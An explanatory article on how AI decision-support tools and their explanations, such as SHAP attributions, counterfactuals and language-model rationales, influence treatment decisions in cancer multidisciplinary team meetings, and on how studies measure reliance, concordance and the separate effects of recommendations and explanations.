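# How AI explanations affect treatment decisions in cancer team meetings

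## How cancer teams decide, and where AI tools enter

In most of Europe, North America and Australia, a group of specialists called a multidisciplinary team (MDT) recommends how to treat a person with cancer. The team makes its recommendations at regular MDT meetings, also known as tumour boards. Some teams now also have a decision-support tool, which is software that takes in a patient's details and returns a recommended treatment, a prediction or a risk group. Many of these tools add an explanation, which here means anything on the screen that gives reasons for the output, such as a list of the patient factors that counted most, a guideline reference or a paragraph of reasoning.

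Researchers have mostly studied AI explanations with one clinician at a time. In an MDT meeting, by contrast, a group makes the decision quickly, and a few people do most of the talking.

### Inside the meeting

The core members of a cancer team are surgeons, oncologists (who give drugs and radiotherapy), radiologists (who read the scans), pathologists (who examine the tissue) and specialist cancer nurses, with a coordinator who keeps the list. Patients do not normally attend the meetings. For *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (2023), Soukup, Lamb and colleagues filmed 30 meetings of three British teams, which treated breast, bowel and gynaecological cancers. Members sat in a U facing two large screens, one for the patient's form and the other for scans or tissue slides. In the bowel cancer team, the pathologist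 and the oncologist dialled in from another hospital.

Someone opens the discussion by summarizing the patient's age, symptoms and test results. The radiologist and pathologist give their findings, and the team discusses treatment. A senior member proposes a plan, and if no one objects, the team adopts it without a vote. Agreement can be brief. In one breast case, a surgeon asked the radiologist about the images, got a "yeah" and moved on.

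Team discussions do not always end with a single recommendation. Hahlweg, Didi and colleagues observed 249 cases at a Hamburg cancer centre for *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings* (2017). The teams made one recommendation in 64% of cases, more than one in 10%, and none in 25%. Cases where members voiced more uncertainty were more likely to end with several options.

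The team only recommends a treatment plan. A treating doctor then takes it to the patient, who can refuse it. *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care* (Wihl, Rosell and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier studies, 10% to 30% of recommendations were never carried out. Doctors don't all agree on who is legally responsible for the plan. Carl He's review *Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (2024) cites an Australian consensus that every doctor who takes part owes the patient a duty of care. Yet in a survey of 18 Australian teams, only 48% of doctors believed they were individually liable for the decisions. Under the consensus view, a doctor who joins the discussion and does not challenge an AI tool's bad suggestion would share responsibility for it.

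### Where meetings fall short

The obvious problem is lack of time. In the 624 discussions behind Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017), the average patient got three minutes, more than half got two minutes or less, and about three people contributed to each discussion. In a companion analysis of the filmed British meetings, *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (2022), Soukup, Lamb and colleagues timed the shortest discussions at six seconds and the longest at over 15 minutes.

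Caseloads are still heavy. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,455 British staff in mid-2025. The typical meeting on upper digestive cancers, such as cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet), had 11 to 20 people covering 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours. Breast teams typically covered 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours. An explanation that takes a minute to read would take up a large part of the time available for each patient.

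Teams also often lack information they need. In the 2022 analysis, Soukup and colleagues found administrative problems in about 30% of cases, and in roughly half of those a scan or pathology result was not ready. About another 16% of cases had an attendance problem, usually because a specialist needed for the decision was absent.

Surgeons dominate cancer team discussions. In the 24 discussions that Soukup and colleagues transcribed in full, surgeons spoke for 47% of the time on average, and for 63% in the bowel cancer team. Specialist nurses spoke for 4% overall, though that is hard to reconcile with the 15% in the paper's table for the bowel cancer team. This sample is small, but other evidence also suggests that nurses contribute little. The review by He cites an observational study in which a specialist nurse gave input in only 58 of nearly 1,500 discussions.

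Silence is also a poor measure of agreement. In an Australian survey that He describes, 85% of doctors had disagreed with treatment recommendations, and 71% did not voice dissent. A study that records only the team's final plan will miss this unspoken disagreement, including any private doubts about an AI tool.

Teams rarely discuss what patients want. Wihl and colleagues observed 336 discussions in three Swedish teams and noted every remark about the patient as a person. Other illnesses came up in 48.5% of cases, physical condition in 48.2%, and the patient's own preferences in 4.2%. The observers could record only what people said aloud, so some preferences may have been in the notes, but a preference that nobody mentions is unlikely to affect the discussion.

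The evidence that these meetings help patients live longer is mixed. Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues (2024), in *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer*, followed 6,837 Swedish patients. Those whose cases went to a meeting had a median survival of 10.7 months, against 4.5 months for the rest. After adjustment for age, stage, other illnesses and several other factors, their risk of death at any given time was 28% lower. The title overstates this result, because a registry study can't prove that the meetings caused the difference. Doctors may have left out patients who were already doing badly. The odds of having a case go to a meeting were about a quarter as high for patients in their eighties as for those under 50, and the adjustment did not include frailty.

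Bräuner, Mashkoor and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Conducting a Multidisciplinary Team Conference and Short- and Long-Term Outcomes*, found no such benefit. They matched 3,143 Danish bowel cancer patients who had a meeting before surgery with 3,143 who did not, and saw no significant difference in complications or deaths. But every patient in the study had surgery, so it could not detect a benefit if meetings help mainly by deciding who should have surgery at all. An early lung cancer review, summarised in *The impact of tumor board on cancer care*, found only weak evidence that meetings improve survival but stronger evidence that they change treatment.

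### One patient's three minutes

Mrs Avery, an invented patient, is 78. She has a squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer of the lining, in the middle of her oesophagus (gullet). It has grown through the muscle wall and probably reached one lymph node but has not spread further, and a surgeon could remove it. She also has emphysema, has lost eight kilograms, and has to stop for breath halfway up a flight of stairs.

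The team has four realistic options. The first, which is standard for a fit patient, is chemotherapy and radiotherapy to shrink the tumour, followed by surgery to remove the oesophagus. The second is surgery alone. The third is a full course of chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery, which can cure some squamous cancers. The fourth is only to relieve her symptoms. The standard plan is especially risky for her because treatment before surgery can weaken a frail person so much that the operation is no longer possible.

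Mrs Avery is number 23 on a list of 31. The surgeon who met her summarises her case. The radiologist scrolls through the scan and confirms that there is no distant spread, and the pathologist confirms the tumour type. The oncologist asks about her lungs. The breathing test results are not back yet, but the surgeon thought she looked "reasonable" in clinic. Mrs Avery told the specialist nurse last week that she fears losing her independence more than dying sooner, but nobody asks the nurse, who does not interrupt. The chair proposes chemotherapy and radiotherapy and then surgery, if the breathing test allows. No one objects, so the coordinator records the plan and the team moves on to the next patient.

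The plan follows the guideline, and nothing in that discussion was negligent. But the plan relies on one surgeon's impression of her fitness and leaves out what she said she wanted.

### Three places for a tool

AI tools can enter as early as case preparation, by collecting records, summarising them or producing a recommendation. NAVIFY Tumor Board pulls patient data from different hospital systems, and He cites early studies in which it cut preparation time. A tool could also help to decide which patients need a discussion. That use may grow in Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists' *Royal colleges call for reform of ‘inefficient’ cancer treatment decision-making* (2025) set out a joint proposal by five medical bodies to keep meetings for the most complex cases. If only the surgeon sees the output on Mrs Avery before the meeting, it can still influence the opening summary, and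 the others may not know that it did.

During the discussion, the team can put the output on the screen beside the scans, where everyone can see and challenge it. This takes up some of her three minutes, and if the output appears before anyone has spoken, the whole conversation may start from it.

A team can also keep the AI tool's output hidden until it has a provisional plan, then use the output as a check. Members are less likely to simply copy the tool if they have already formed their own view. But they may be reluctant to reopen a case they have just closed when they still have others to discuss.

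British staff are divided about AI tools. The Royal College of Radiologists analysed 693 survey comments about AI and classed 327 as open to trying it, 281 as unsure and 85 as against. The most common concern was that hospitals should get their basic computer systems working first. This concern is reasonable, because an AI tool needs the same test results that so often fail to arrive. Researchers in one Dutch evaluation of a guideline tool had to leave out 16.6% of cases because information was missing (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*).

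### The main kinds of tool

Wu and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of AI tools for cancer treatment decisions, covering 23,158 patients. The tools produce their outputs in quite different ways, so the possible explanations of those outputs also differ.

A guideline decision tree turns a published guideline into branching questions about factors such as tumour type and stage, with a treatment at the end of each branch. Oncoguide, from the Netherlands, and OncoDoc2, from France, work this way. The explanation is the path through the tree, which a clinician can check step by step. These tools work less well where the guideline gives little guidance. Advanced age and other illnesses, both of which apply to Mrs Avery, are common reasons for a team to depart from the tools' recommendations.

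Machine-learned risk models find patterns in the records of past patients and usually give a probability. Some estimate an outcome, such as the chance of dying after surgery, while others predict which treatment doctors would choose. Wu and colleagues' review includes a British model of the second kind, built on 399 patients with oesophageal cancer. Age was a significant factor in whether it predicted surgery alone or chemotherapy first. That may reflect good judgement about older patients or a habit of undertreating them, and the model's predictions don't show which. A team that read its output as evidence of what works best for Mrs Avery would be misreading it.

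IBM's Watson for Oncology accounts for 26 of the 59 studies, most of them from China and South Korea. It combined American guidelines with the expertise of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Its agreement with local teams varied greatly, partly because some of the drugs it suggested were unavailable or unaffordable where the patients lived.

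Language-model systems take a written case summary and return a recommendation, with as much reasoning as the user asks for. Most of the 15 studies in the review tested versions of ChatGPT now several generations old, often on 20 cases or fewer. Newer designs connect the model to outside sources. In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) describe one that combines the patient's data with official guidelines, and they raise the possibility of replacing the meeting. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, suggests that other designs could simulate the different specialists. It also warns of new kinds of error, such as wrong citations and badly chosen evidence, which can appear in a fluent rationale.

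### Two effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a risk model puts Mrs Avery's chance of dying within 90 days of surgery at 14% (an invented figure). The surgeon had guessed about half that. The team drops the operation and recommends chemotherapy and radiotherapy alone. The model's estimate has changed the decision by itself, as no one has seen an explanation yet.

If the tool also gives an explanation, the team sees a list under the 14% of the factors that raised it, with poor lung function at the top. The oncologist remembers that the breathing test is not back, and the coordinator finds that the model used a result from two years ago, when Mrs Avery had pneumonia. The team sets the 14% aside and orders a new test. Here the explanation countered the number's influence on the decision. A different list might have reinforced that influence or changed nothing.

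The effect of the recommendation (or, as here, the prediction) is the difference between what a team decides without the tool and what it decides after seeing the output alone. The effect of the explanation is any further change when the team also sees the reasons. If a hospital introduces a tool that already gives its reasons, and then compares decisions before and after, it measures only the two effects combined and cannot tell how much of any improvement came from the explanation.

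Most research on tools for cancer teams measures only concordance, the percentage of cases in which the tool and the team chose the same treatment, often using past cases that the team had decided without the tool. Wu and colleagues included only studies that measured agreement or accuracy in their review, and excluded those that looked only at influence on behaviour. Their 59 studies can therefore show how often a tool's choice would have matched the plan for someone like Mrs Avery, but they were not chosen to show whether seeing the tool's output or explanation would have changed that plan.

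## What an explanation tells the team

The list of factors under Mrs Avery's 14% is only one kind of explanation. A team may also see a ranking of the factors that most affect the model's output overall, a confidence figure, similar past patients, a change in the input that would have altered the output, guideline arguments, cited trials or a paragraph of reasoning. Software produces each of these differently, and a team that mistakes one for another can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate explanation.

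### Dividing up a prediction

Feature attribution gives each patient factor a share of the model's prediction. By far the most widely adopted method in medicine is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

A toy model uses only age and fitness to predict whether a team will offer surgery. Its average prediction across past patients, the baseline, is 0.50. For a patient like Mrs Avery, it predicts 0.40 from her age alone, 0.35 from her fitness alone, and 0.15 from both. Together, the two factors lower the prediction by 0.35 from the baseline, and SHAP divides that reduction between them.

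The effect of each factor depends on the order in which the factors are added. Age lowers the prediction by 0.10 if it is added first, but by 0.20 if it is added after fitness. SHAP calculates each factor's effect in every possible order and averages the results.

| Order | Change from age | Change from fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then fitness | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25 |
| Fitness, then age | 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
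| Average | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The two averages add up to −0.35, exactly the gap between the baseline and her prediction. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* gives the general formula, whose results add up to the gap for any number of factors. With n factors, the formula gives the weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n! to the change a factor makes when it joins a particular set of k others. When there are two factors, every weight is one half. Twenty factors have more than two billion billion possible orders, so software uses shortcuts instead of going through them all.

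The averaging hides how age and fitness interact. Age alone lowers the prediction by 0.10 and fitness alone lowers it by 0.15. The combination of being old and unfit lowers it by another 0.10, which SHAP splits equally between the two. If the team finds that the fitness result belongs to another patient and deletes it, a clinician who saw −0.20 beside fitness would expect the prediction to rise from 0.15 to 0.35, but it would rise to 0.40.

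Real models have more factors and more such combinations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, warn that attributions for a complex model may reveal nothing reliable about how it behaves, and that the user can't tell from the attributions alone whether this is the case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, where a small difference changes the model's answer. These are often the patients a team most wants help with.

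LIME, a related method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights on the screen come from that formula, which may not match the model well.

### Why a large share is not a cause

The toy model predicts what a team will do. Age gets −0.15 because teams offered surgery less often to patients of Mrs Avery's age. The calculation doesn't include how patients fared after surgery, so the −0.15 can't show that surgery would be bad for her.

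A model that predicts outcomes has a similar problem. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of predicting diabetes from a blood glucose reading and whether the person has just eaten a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. Both diabetes and the breakfast raise glucose. If someone has a high reading after that breakfast, the food may account for it, so diabetes is less likely than the reading alone suggests. The breakfast therefore gets a negative share, and it is correct to use the breakfast in the prediction. But a doctor who read the chart as a list of causes would conclude that a carbohydrate-rich breakfast protects against diabetes.

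The same could happen in cancer care. If surgeons had operated only on the strongest patients with heart disease, heart disease might count towards a lower predicted risk in a model of deaths after surgery.

### Changed details and similar patients

To give a counterfactual explanation, the software looks for a small change to the patient's details that would have changed the model's output. For Mrs Avery, it might find that the model would have predicted surgery if her breathing test had been normal. This is useful when a result is missing or doubtful, because the team can see which one to check.

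A counterfactual is less reliable as advice on what to change. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten heart specialists and general physicians rated counterfactual statements 4.2 out of 5 and praised them as "actionable guidance for patient counseling". One statement was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would cut a patient's risk by 15%. A model trained on patient records can show that people with lower cholesterol had lower risk, but the counterfactual doesn't establish whether treatment to lower this patient's cholesterol would have that effect.

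A counterfactual may hold only in a narrow range, even as a description of the model. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan and tells the applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving that much takes two years, and the model may refuse her again because she is now older. With some models, saving more than $14,000 could also lead to a refusal. The paper proposes that the tool's supplier should state which other details can change before the explanation stops being true. Six weeks of exercise might improve Mrs Avery's breathing, but her tumour could grow in the meantime.

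A tool can also show similar past patients. It scores how closely each stored record matches the new patient, then displays the closest few with their treatments and sometimes their outcomes. The match uses only what was recorded, and the records may not show why doctors chose those treatments. If a surgeon operated on one 78-year-old because she looked strong in clinic, and nobody wrote that down, her good recovery is a poor guide to how Mrs Avery would do after surgery.

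### Guidelines, trials and written reasons

Some explanations come from medical knowledge that people put into the software. For a guideline-based tool, clinicians and programmers write rules that count for or against each treatment, and the software checks which rules apply to the patient. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2011), in *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, describe one such tool, MATE, which they were then testing with a breast cancer team in London. MATE highlighted the recommended options, gave the justification for each with a link to the source, and listed the trials the patient could join.

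A team can check this sort of explanation against the guideline, but a list of arguments doesn't show how much weight each should get. For Mrs Avery, the depth of the tumour favours treatment before surgery and the condition of her lungs counts against it, so the team still has to decide which matters more.

A cited trial shows what happened, on average, to the people who took part. The team has to judge whether the patient is similar enough to them. A tool that recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy before surgery for Mrs Avery could correctly cite CROSS, the trial that established the treatment. But she is 78, and CROSS did not enrol anyone over 75.

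When a language model recommends a treatment, it generates both the recommendation and the rationale piece by piece from the case summary, its instructions and any documents it has retrieved. The rationale gives the team an argument for the treatment, but it may not describe what produced the recommendation.

In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study outside cancer care, clinical experts found charts of a patient's symptoms easiest to interpret when they came with a short written summary. But a team could also read an accurate case summary followed by a well-written argument for a treatment that specialists would reject. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated several language models on cases from at least four institutions. Average scores ranged from 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5 for case summaries, but only from 2.0 to 3.6 for recommendations.

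Written output is more useful when it contains a fact the team can check. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), a team saw language models' suggestions for 17 patients after making its own decisions. In one case, the text pointed to a follow-up examination that nobody had done, which substantially improved the plan.

### A model of one team's habits

The fullest example of an explained model for cancer teams comes from Southampton, a specialist centre in England. *Insights from explainable AI in oesophageal cancer team decisions* (2024) describes a random forest that Thavanesan, Farahi and colleagues trained on the Southampton team's decisions for 893 patients from 2010 to 2022. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. This one predicts which of four plans the team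 chose: chemotherapy then surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy then surgery, surgery alone, or palliative care, which does not aim to cure.

The model reproduced the team's choices well, with an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.88 and 0.99 for the four plans. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who had the plan higher than a random patient who did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

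The model leaves out one of Mrs Avery's options, a full course of chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. The researchers excluded it because it was too rare at Southampton for the model to learn. An explanation of the model's output would not reveal this omission to the team, because attributions cover only the options in the model.

The researchers then ranked factors across all patients by overall factor importance, which measures how much each factor helped the trees separate patients into treatment groups. Age came third, with 16.1% of the total, behind distant spread of the cancer and performance status (a simple grade of how active the patient is). Among patients whose treatment aimed at a cure, age came first.

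Age's exact rank is open to doubt. This way of measuring importance tends to rank factors with many possible values too high, and age has far more of them than tumour stage. The group's later survey paper describes the same ranking as permutation-based, a different calculation in which the software shuffles one factor among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions get.

A ranking also can't show whether a factor makes a treatment more or less likely, or whether it mattered for the patient under discussion. To find the direction, the researchers used partial dependence. They changed every patient's age step by step, kept the other details the same and averaged the new predictions. Age made little difference below 75. Above 75, the predicted likelihood of surgery alone and palliative care rose, and that of chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery fell. Thavanesan (2026),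 in *The application of machine learning to the multidisciplinary assessment and management*, later put the turning point at about 77. These results are stronger evidence that age affects the model's predictions than its place in the ranking is.

When the researchers showed the team these results, members at first believed that they did not routinely consider age. After feedback sessions, they accepted that age had influenced their decisions, perhaps subconsciously. Teams rarely see what influences their own decisions, and showing them may be the best use of the model so far. But the paper does not report whether the team changed how it treated older patients afterwards.

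The influence of age doesn't show whether the team was wrong, as was also the case with the smaller British model in Wu and colleagues' review. Age may stand in for frailty, which the model did not include, and the lack of patients over 75 in trials such as CROSS could also have made doctors cautious. To find out, researchers would need to compare how similar patients did under different treatments, but Thavanesan and colleagues deliberately modelled only the decision.

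In the next study, *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool*, Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to a second hospital, training models on 953 Southampton patients and testing them on 978 from Oxford. The random forest's average AUC was 0.883 at Southampton and 0.891 at Oxford, and two other types of model also scored close to 0.89 at Oxford. These results are good evidence that the models learned more than patterns specific to Southampton.

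The scores at Oxford were lower for chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy before surgery, at 0.82 to 0.84. The paper attributes this to local habit, because Southampton used the combination more, while Oxford preferred chemotherapy alone except in squamous cancers. It also notes that early results from the ESOPEC trial now favour chemotherapy over the combination for non-squamous cancers. A model trained on Southampton's past decisions would keep predicting the combination for many of these patients. Its explanation could accurately list the factors behind a prediction even when the predicted treatment was no longer good advice.

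The researchers write that they chose to map what the team does, rather than model the "best decision", because the field has no agreed measure that covers everything patients care about. They did not directly test whether the models were fair.

The resulting tool shows a probability for every plan, with a LIME explanation. It can process a list of patients, sort them by confidence and use traffic-light colours to flag the uncertain ones for discussion. Confidence means how strongly the model favours one plan. If the tool shows 90% for surgery, it estimates a 90% chance that the team would choose surgery, which is no assurance that surgery will work. If a team had always sent a certain group of patients to palliative care, rightly or wrongly, the model would probably predict palliative care for the next such patient with high confidence.

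### What clinicians say matters

*Health care professionals' perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems* (Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues, 2025) compares the factors that 60 members of oesophageal cancer teams in Britain and Ireland said guide their decisions with those that count most in the Southampton model. Distant spread and performance status ranked highest in both. Age ranked third in the model and ninth among the clinicians. No clinician put gender in their top ten, but it counted for more in the model than any single illness besides the cancer.

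These gaps could mean that clinicians don't know what drives their choices. But the survey compared the stated views of people from many hospitals with the recorded decisions of one, Southampton, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between Southampton and other hospitals.

Heart failure and dementia accounted for only 0.2% and 0.04% of the importance in the model, although more than 97% of respondents called each of them important. Webb and colleagues suggest that the model had too few cases. The 2024 data support this, since only 21 of the 893 patients had heart failure and ten had dementia. All ten patients with dementia received palliative care, as did 17 of the 21 with heart failure, so the Southampton team may have given these illnesses great weight too. An overall ranking puts a rare factor near the bottom even when it decides the case for the few people who have it. With only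 ten examples, the model is also a weak guide for new patients with dementia.

The model leaves out some things that matter to clinicians. Respondents named lung function tests, frailty, weight loss and support at home. In Mrs Avery's case, its inputs would include her chronic lung disease, but not her test results, her eight-kilogram weight loss or her fear of losing her independence. None of these could appear in its list of reasons, however much they affected her.

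Patient preference is also missing, partly because the team often doesn't know it at the first meeting. In the survey, 88% of respondents called it important and 69% said their teams routinely discuss it in meetings. The second figure seems high compared with the Swedish meetings that Wihl and colleagues observed, where preferences rarely came up.

Clinicians seemed fairly willing to use such a tool. Their median likelihood of using one was 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, though answers covered the whole range. Only 33 of the 60 respondents answered that question, and 22 described barriers to using a tool. The response rate was only about 6% to 8%, and people who disliked the idea may have been more likely to give up before the end. Respondents wanted to be able to examine the reasoning behind each recommendation. One surgeon, whose team covers 40 patients in 90 minutes, said a tool would have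 to be "very quick and very useful". Respondents did not see the model's factor rankings in the survey, so their answers concern the general idea of such a tool.

### Who can check the reasons

Clinicians can check an explanation only if they understand it. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists to judge how far lung cancers had spread, with mock AI advice and several kinds of explanation. Heatmaps, a form of feature attribution for images, helped them check whether the software had picked out the right spots on the scan, but gave little insight into how it got from those spots to a cancer stage. A decision tree showed this but took more effort to read. When an explanation exposed a flaw in the AI's logic, the radiologists often blamed the explanation.

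Those radiologists were at least looking at material they work with every day. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy about a planned tool that would use scans of people with lung cancer to detect the early stages of cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat. The clinicians saw an imaginary patient's SHAP list of measurements, such as the fat around the torso and the size of particular muscles.

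Seven of the 13 participants had said that an explanation was essential, and some wanted one to justify treatment to the patient. Most recognised at least some of the names on the list, but ten said they could not use it to judge whether the AI was right. The two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who read this kind of scan and have little direct contact with these patients. The oncologists and palliative care doctors who would have to explain the result to a patient could not use the list. The study was small and the tool unfinished. A model based on weight loss or appetite might have suited these doctors better.

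A team meeting could help with this because someone who reads scans is usually there and can say whether the measurements look plausible. That person would need to see the list and speak up before the team moves on.

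## How the effect of an explanation is measured

Explaining an AI tool's output to a cancer team might change the patient's treatment, or it might only lengthen the meeting. To find out, researchers have to compare what teams decide with and without the explanation while keeping the output the same. Few studies of cancer teams have done this.

### The minimum comparison

A study needs three groups, or arms, of clinicians. One decides without AI, one sees only the tool's output, and one sees the same output with an explanation.

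| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Output alone, against no AI | The effect of the recommendation |
| Output with explanation, against output alone | The effect of the explanation |
| Output with explanation, against no AI | Both effects combined |

A study that compares only no AI with an AI tool that explains its recommendations can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the recommendations. Even if decisions improve, the explanations may have done some harm that the recommendations outweighed.

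Comparing explained AI advice only with no advice could be misleading, as a study of individual doctors shows. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug and fluid doses for written cases of sepsis. When doctors saw only the AI's suggested dose, the fluid rates they chose differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen without advice. When the suggestion came with the factors behind it, the difference was 85 ml an hour. If the researchers had left out the arm with the suggestion alone, they could have attributed the change to the explanation, even though it was about as large without one.

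To measure what an explanation adds, a study also needs a middle arm in which doctors see the AI's recommendation without the explanation. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 doctors each wrote treatment plans for nine cases: three unaided, three with reference material and three with an AI system that drew on the same knowledge base. Average scores out of 100 were 53, 61 and 66, so more than half of the improvement came with the reference material alone. The AI system presented treatment options and reasoning together, so the study can't show what the reasoning added.

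Each arm also needs cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong. Suppose a tool is right for 80 patients out of 100, and an explanation makes clinicians five percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. They make four more good decisions and one more bad one, so accuracy rises by three points, although they are no better at spotting bad advice. If the tool were right for only 40 patients, the same explanation would lower accuracy by one point.

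*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested individuals rather than teams, and its results need to be broken down by whether the advice was right or wrong. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

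Many medical studies don't report separate results for right and wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI, and only 13 analysed the two separately.

### Measuring reliance

When the advice is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the clinician moves from their first estimate toward the tool's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a clinician first puts a patient's risk of dying after surgery at 10%, the tool gives 30%, and the clinician settles on 20%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

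Weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5

The clinician has moved half of the way to the advice. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means that the clinician adopted the tool's figure. (The appendix to a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2 here.)

The weight of advice can be extreme or undefined when the first estimate is close to the advice. If a clinician starts at 29%, sees advice of 30% and ends on 32%, the weight is 3. If the clinician starts at exactly 30%, it is undefined. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, capped values at 1 and left out the undefined ones. The 283 palliative care clinicians in the trial estimated whether people with advanced cancer would live two more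 weeks, then saw another estimate. The average weight was 0.44 when the researchers attributed this advice to an algorithm and 0.31 when they attributed it to another clinician. An average of 0.44 could come from most clinicians moving a little under half of the way to the advice, or from a mixture of clinicians who ignored it and clinicians who adopted it.

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the formula that ignores plus and minus signs, so a clinician who moves away from the advice appears to have moved towards it.

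When a team chooses between surgery and radiotherapy, researchers count how often it changes its choice, because the decision isn't a number whose shift they could measure. The table shows an invented team that makes a first choice for each of 100 patients, sees the tool's advice and makes a final choice. When the team's first choice and the tool's advice are both wrong in this example, they are the same treatment.

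| First choice | Advice | Patients | Final choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **78** |

- **Rate of switching to right advice** = switches from wrong to right / cases with a wrong first choice and right advice = 12/20 = 60%
- **Rate of switching to wrong advice** = switches from right to wrong / cases with a right first choice and wrong advice = 4/10 = 40%
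- **Change in accuracy** = final accuracy − first accuracy = 78% − 70% = 8 percentage points

The eight-point improvement is 12 corrections minus four new mistakes. An explanation can increase both corrections and new mistakes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), another experiment on individuals, participants who saw similar examples switched to correct advice more often than those who saw feature attributions. But the participants who saw similar examples kept their own correct answers less often than those who saw no explanation.

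Studies also define over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the 22 studies they reviewed counted every case in which someone's final decision agreed with wrong advice. By that definition, the invented team over-relied in 14 of the 20 wrong-advice cases, or 70%. Most of the other studies looked only at cases where the first choice was right and the advice was wrong, which gives 40% for the same decisions.

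Trust ratings don't measure how much people use a tool's advice. Panigutti and colleagues asked 28 health workers, mostly nurses, to estimate patients' chances of a heart attack with advice from an AI tool, then rate the tool's reliability, predictability and efficiency from 1 to 5. Adding an explanation raised the median weight of advice from 0 to 0.31, while stated trust barely differed. All the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether the explanation would also lead people to follow wrong advice.

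Other studies confirm that stated trust predicts behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Clinicians in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported less trust in some AI advice than in a familiar scoring rule, yet were more likely to agree with the AI. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than other doctors did.

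### Why concordance measures none of this

In the invented example, the tool's advice matches the team's first choice for 70 patients, so concordance is 70%. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models with a tumour board's past decisions on 300 patients. Such a comparison can show whether a model is good enough to test with a team, but the clinicians receive no advice to follow or reject.

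Concordance measures how often a tool agrees with the team, which differs from accuracy because the team may be wrong. A tool that disagreed with the team only when the team had made a mistake would have lower concordance than one that repeated every mistake.

If the team sees the advice, concordance in the example rises from 70% to 86%, but in a quarter of the 16 extra matches, the advice led the team to abandon the right treatment.

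### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | What clinicians want from an explanation, and why | People may not act as they say they would |
| Vignette experiment | How an explanation changes choices on written cases | No real patient, and usually no team |
| Before-and-after study | Whether decisions changed after a tool arrived | Something else may have caused the change |
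| Simulated meetings | How a team handles an explanation, even of wrong advice | The decisions have no consequences |
| Crossover trial | How the same people decide under different conditions | They remember what they learned earlier |
| Cluster-randomised trial | The effect on whole teams in routine care | It needs many teams |

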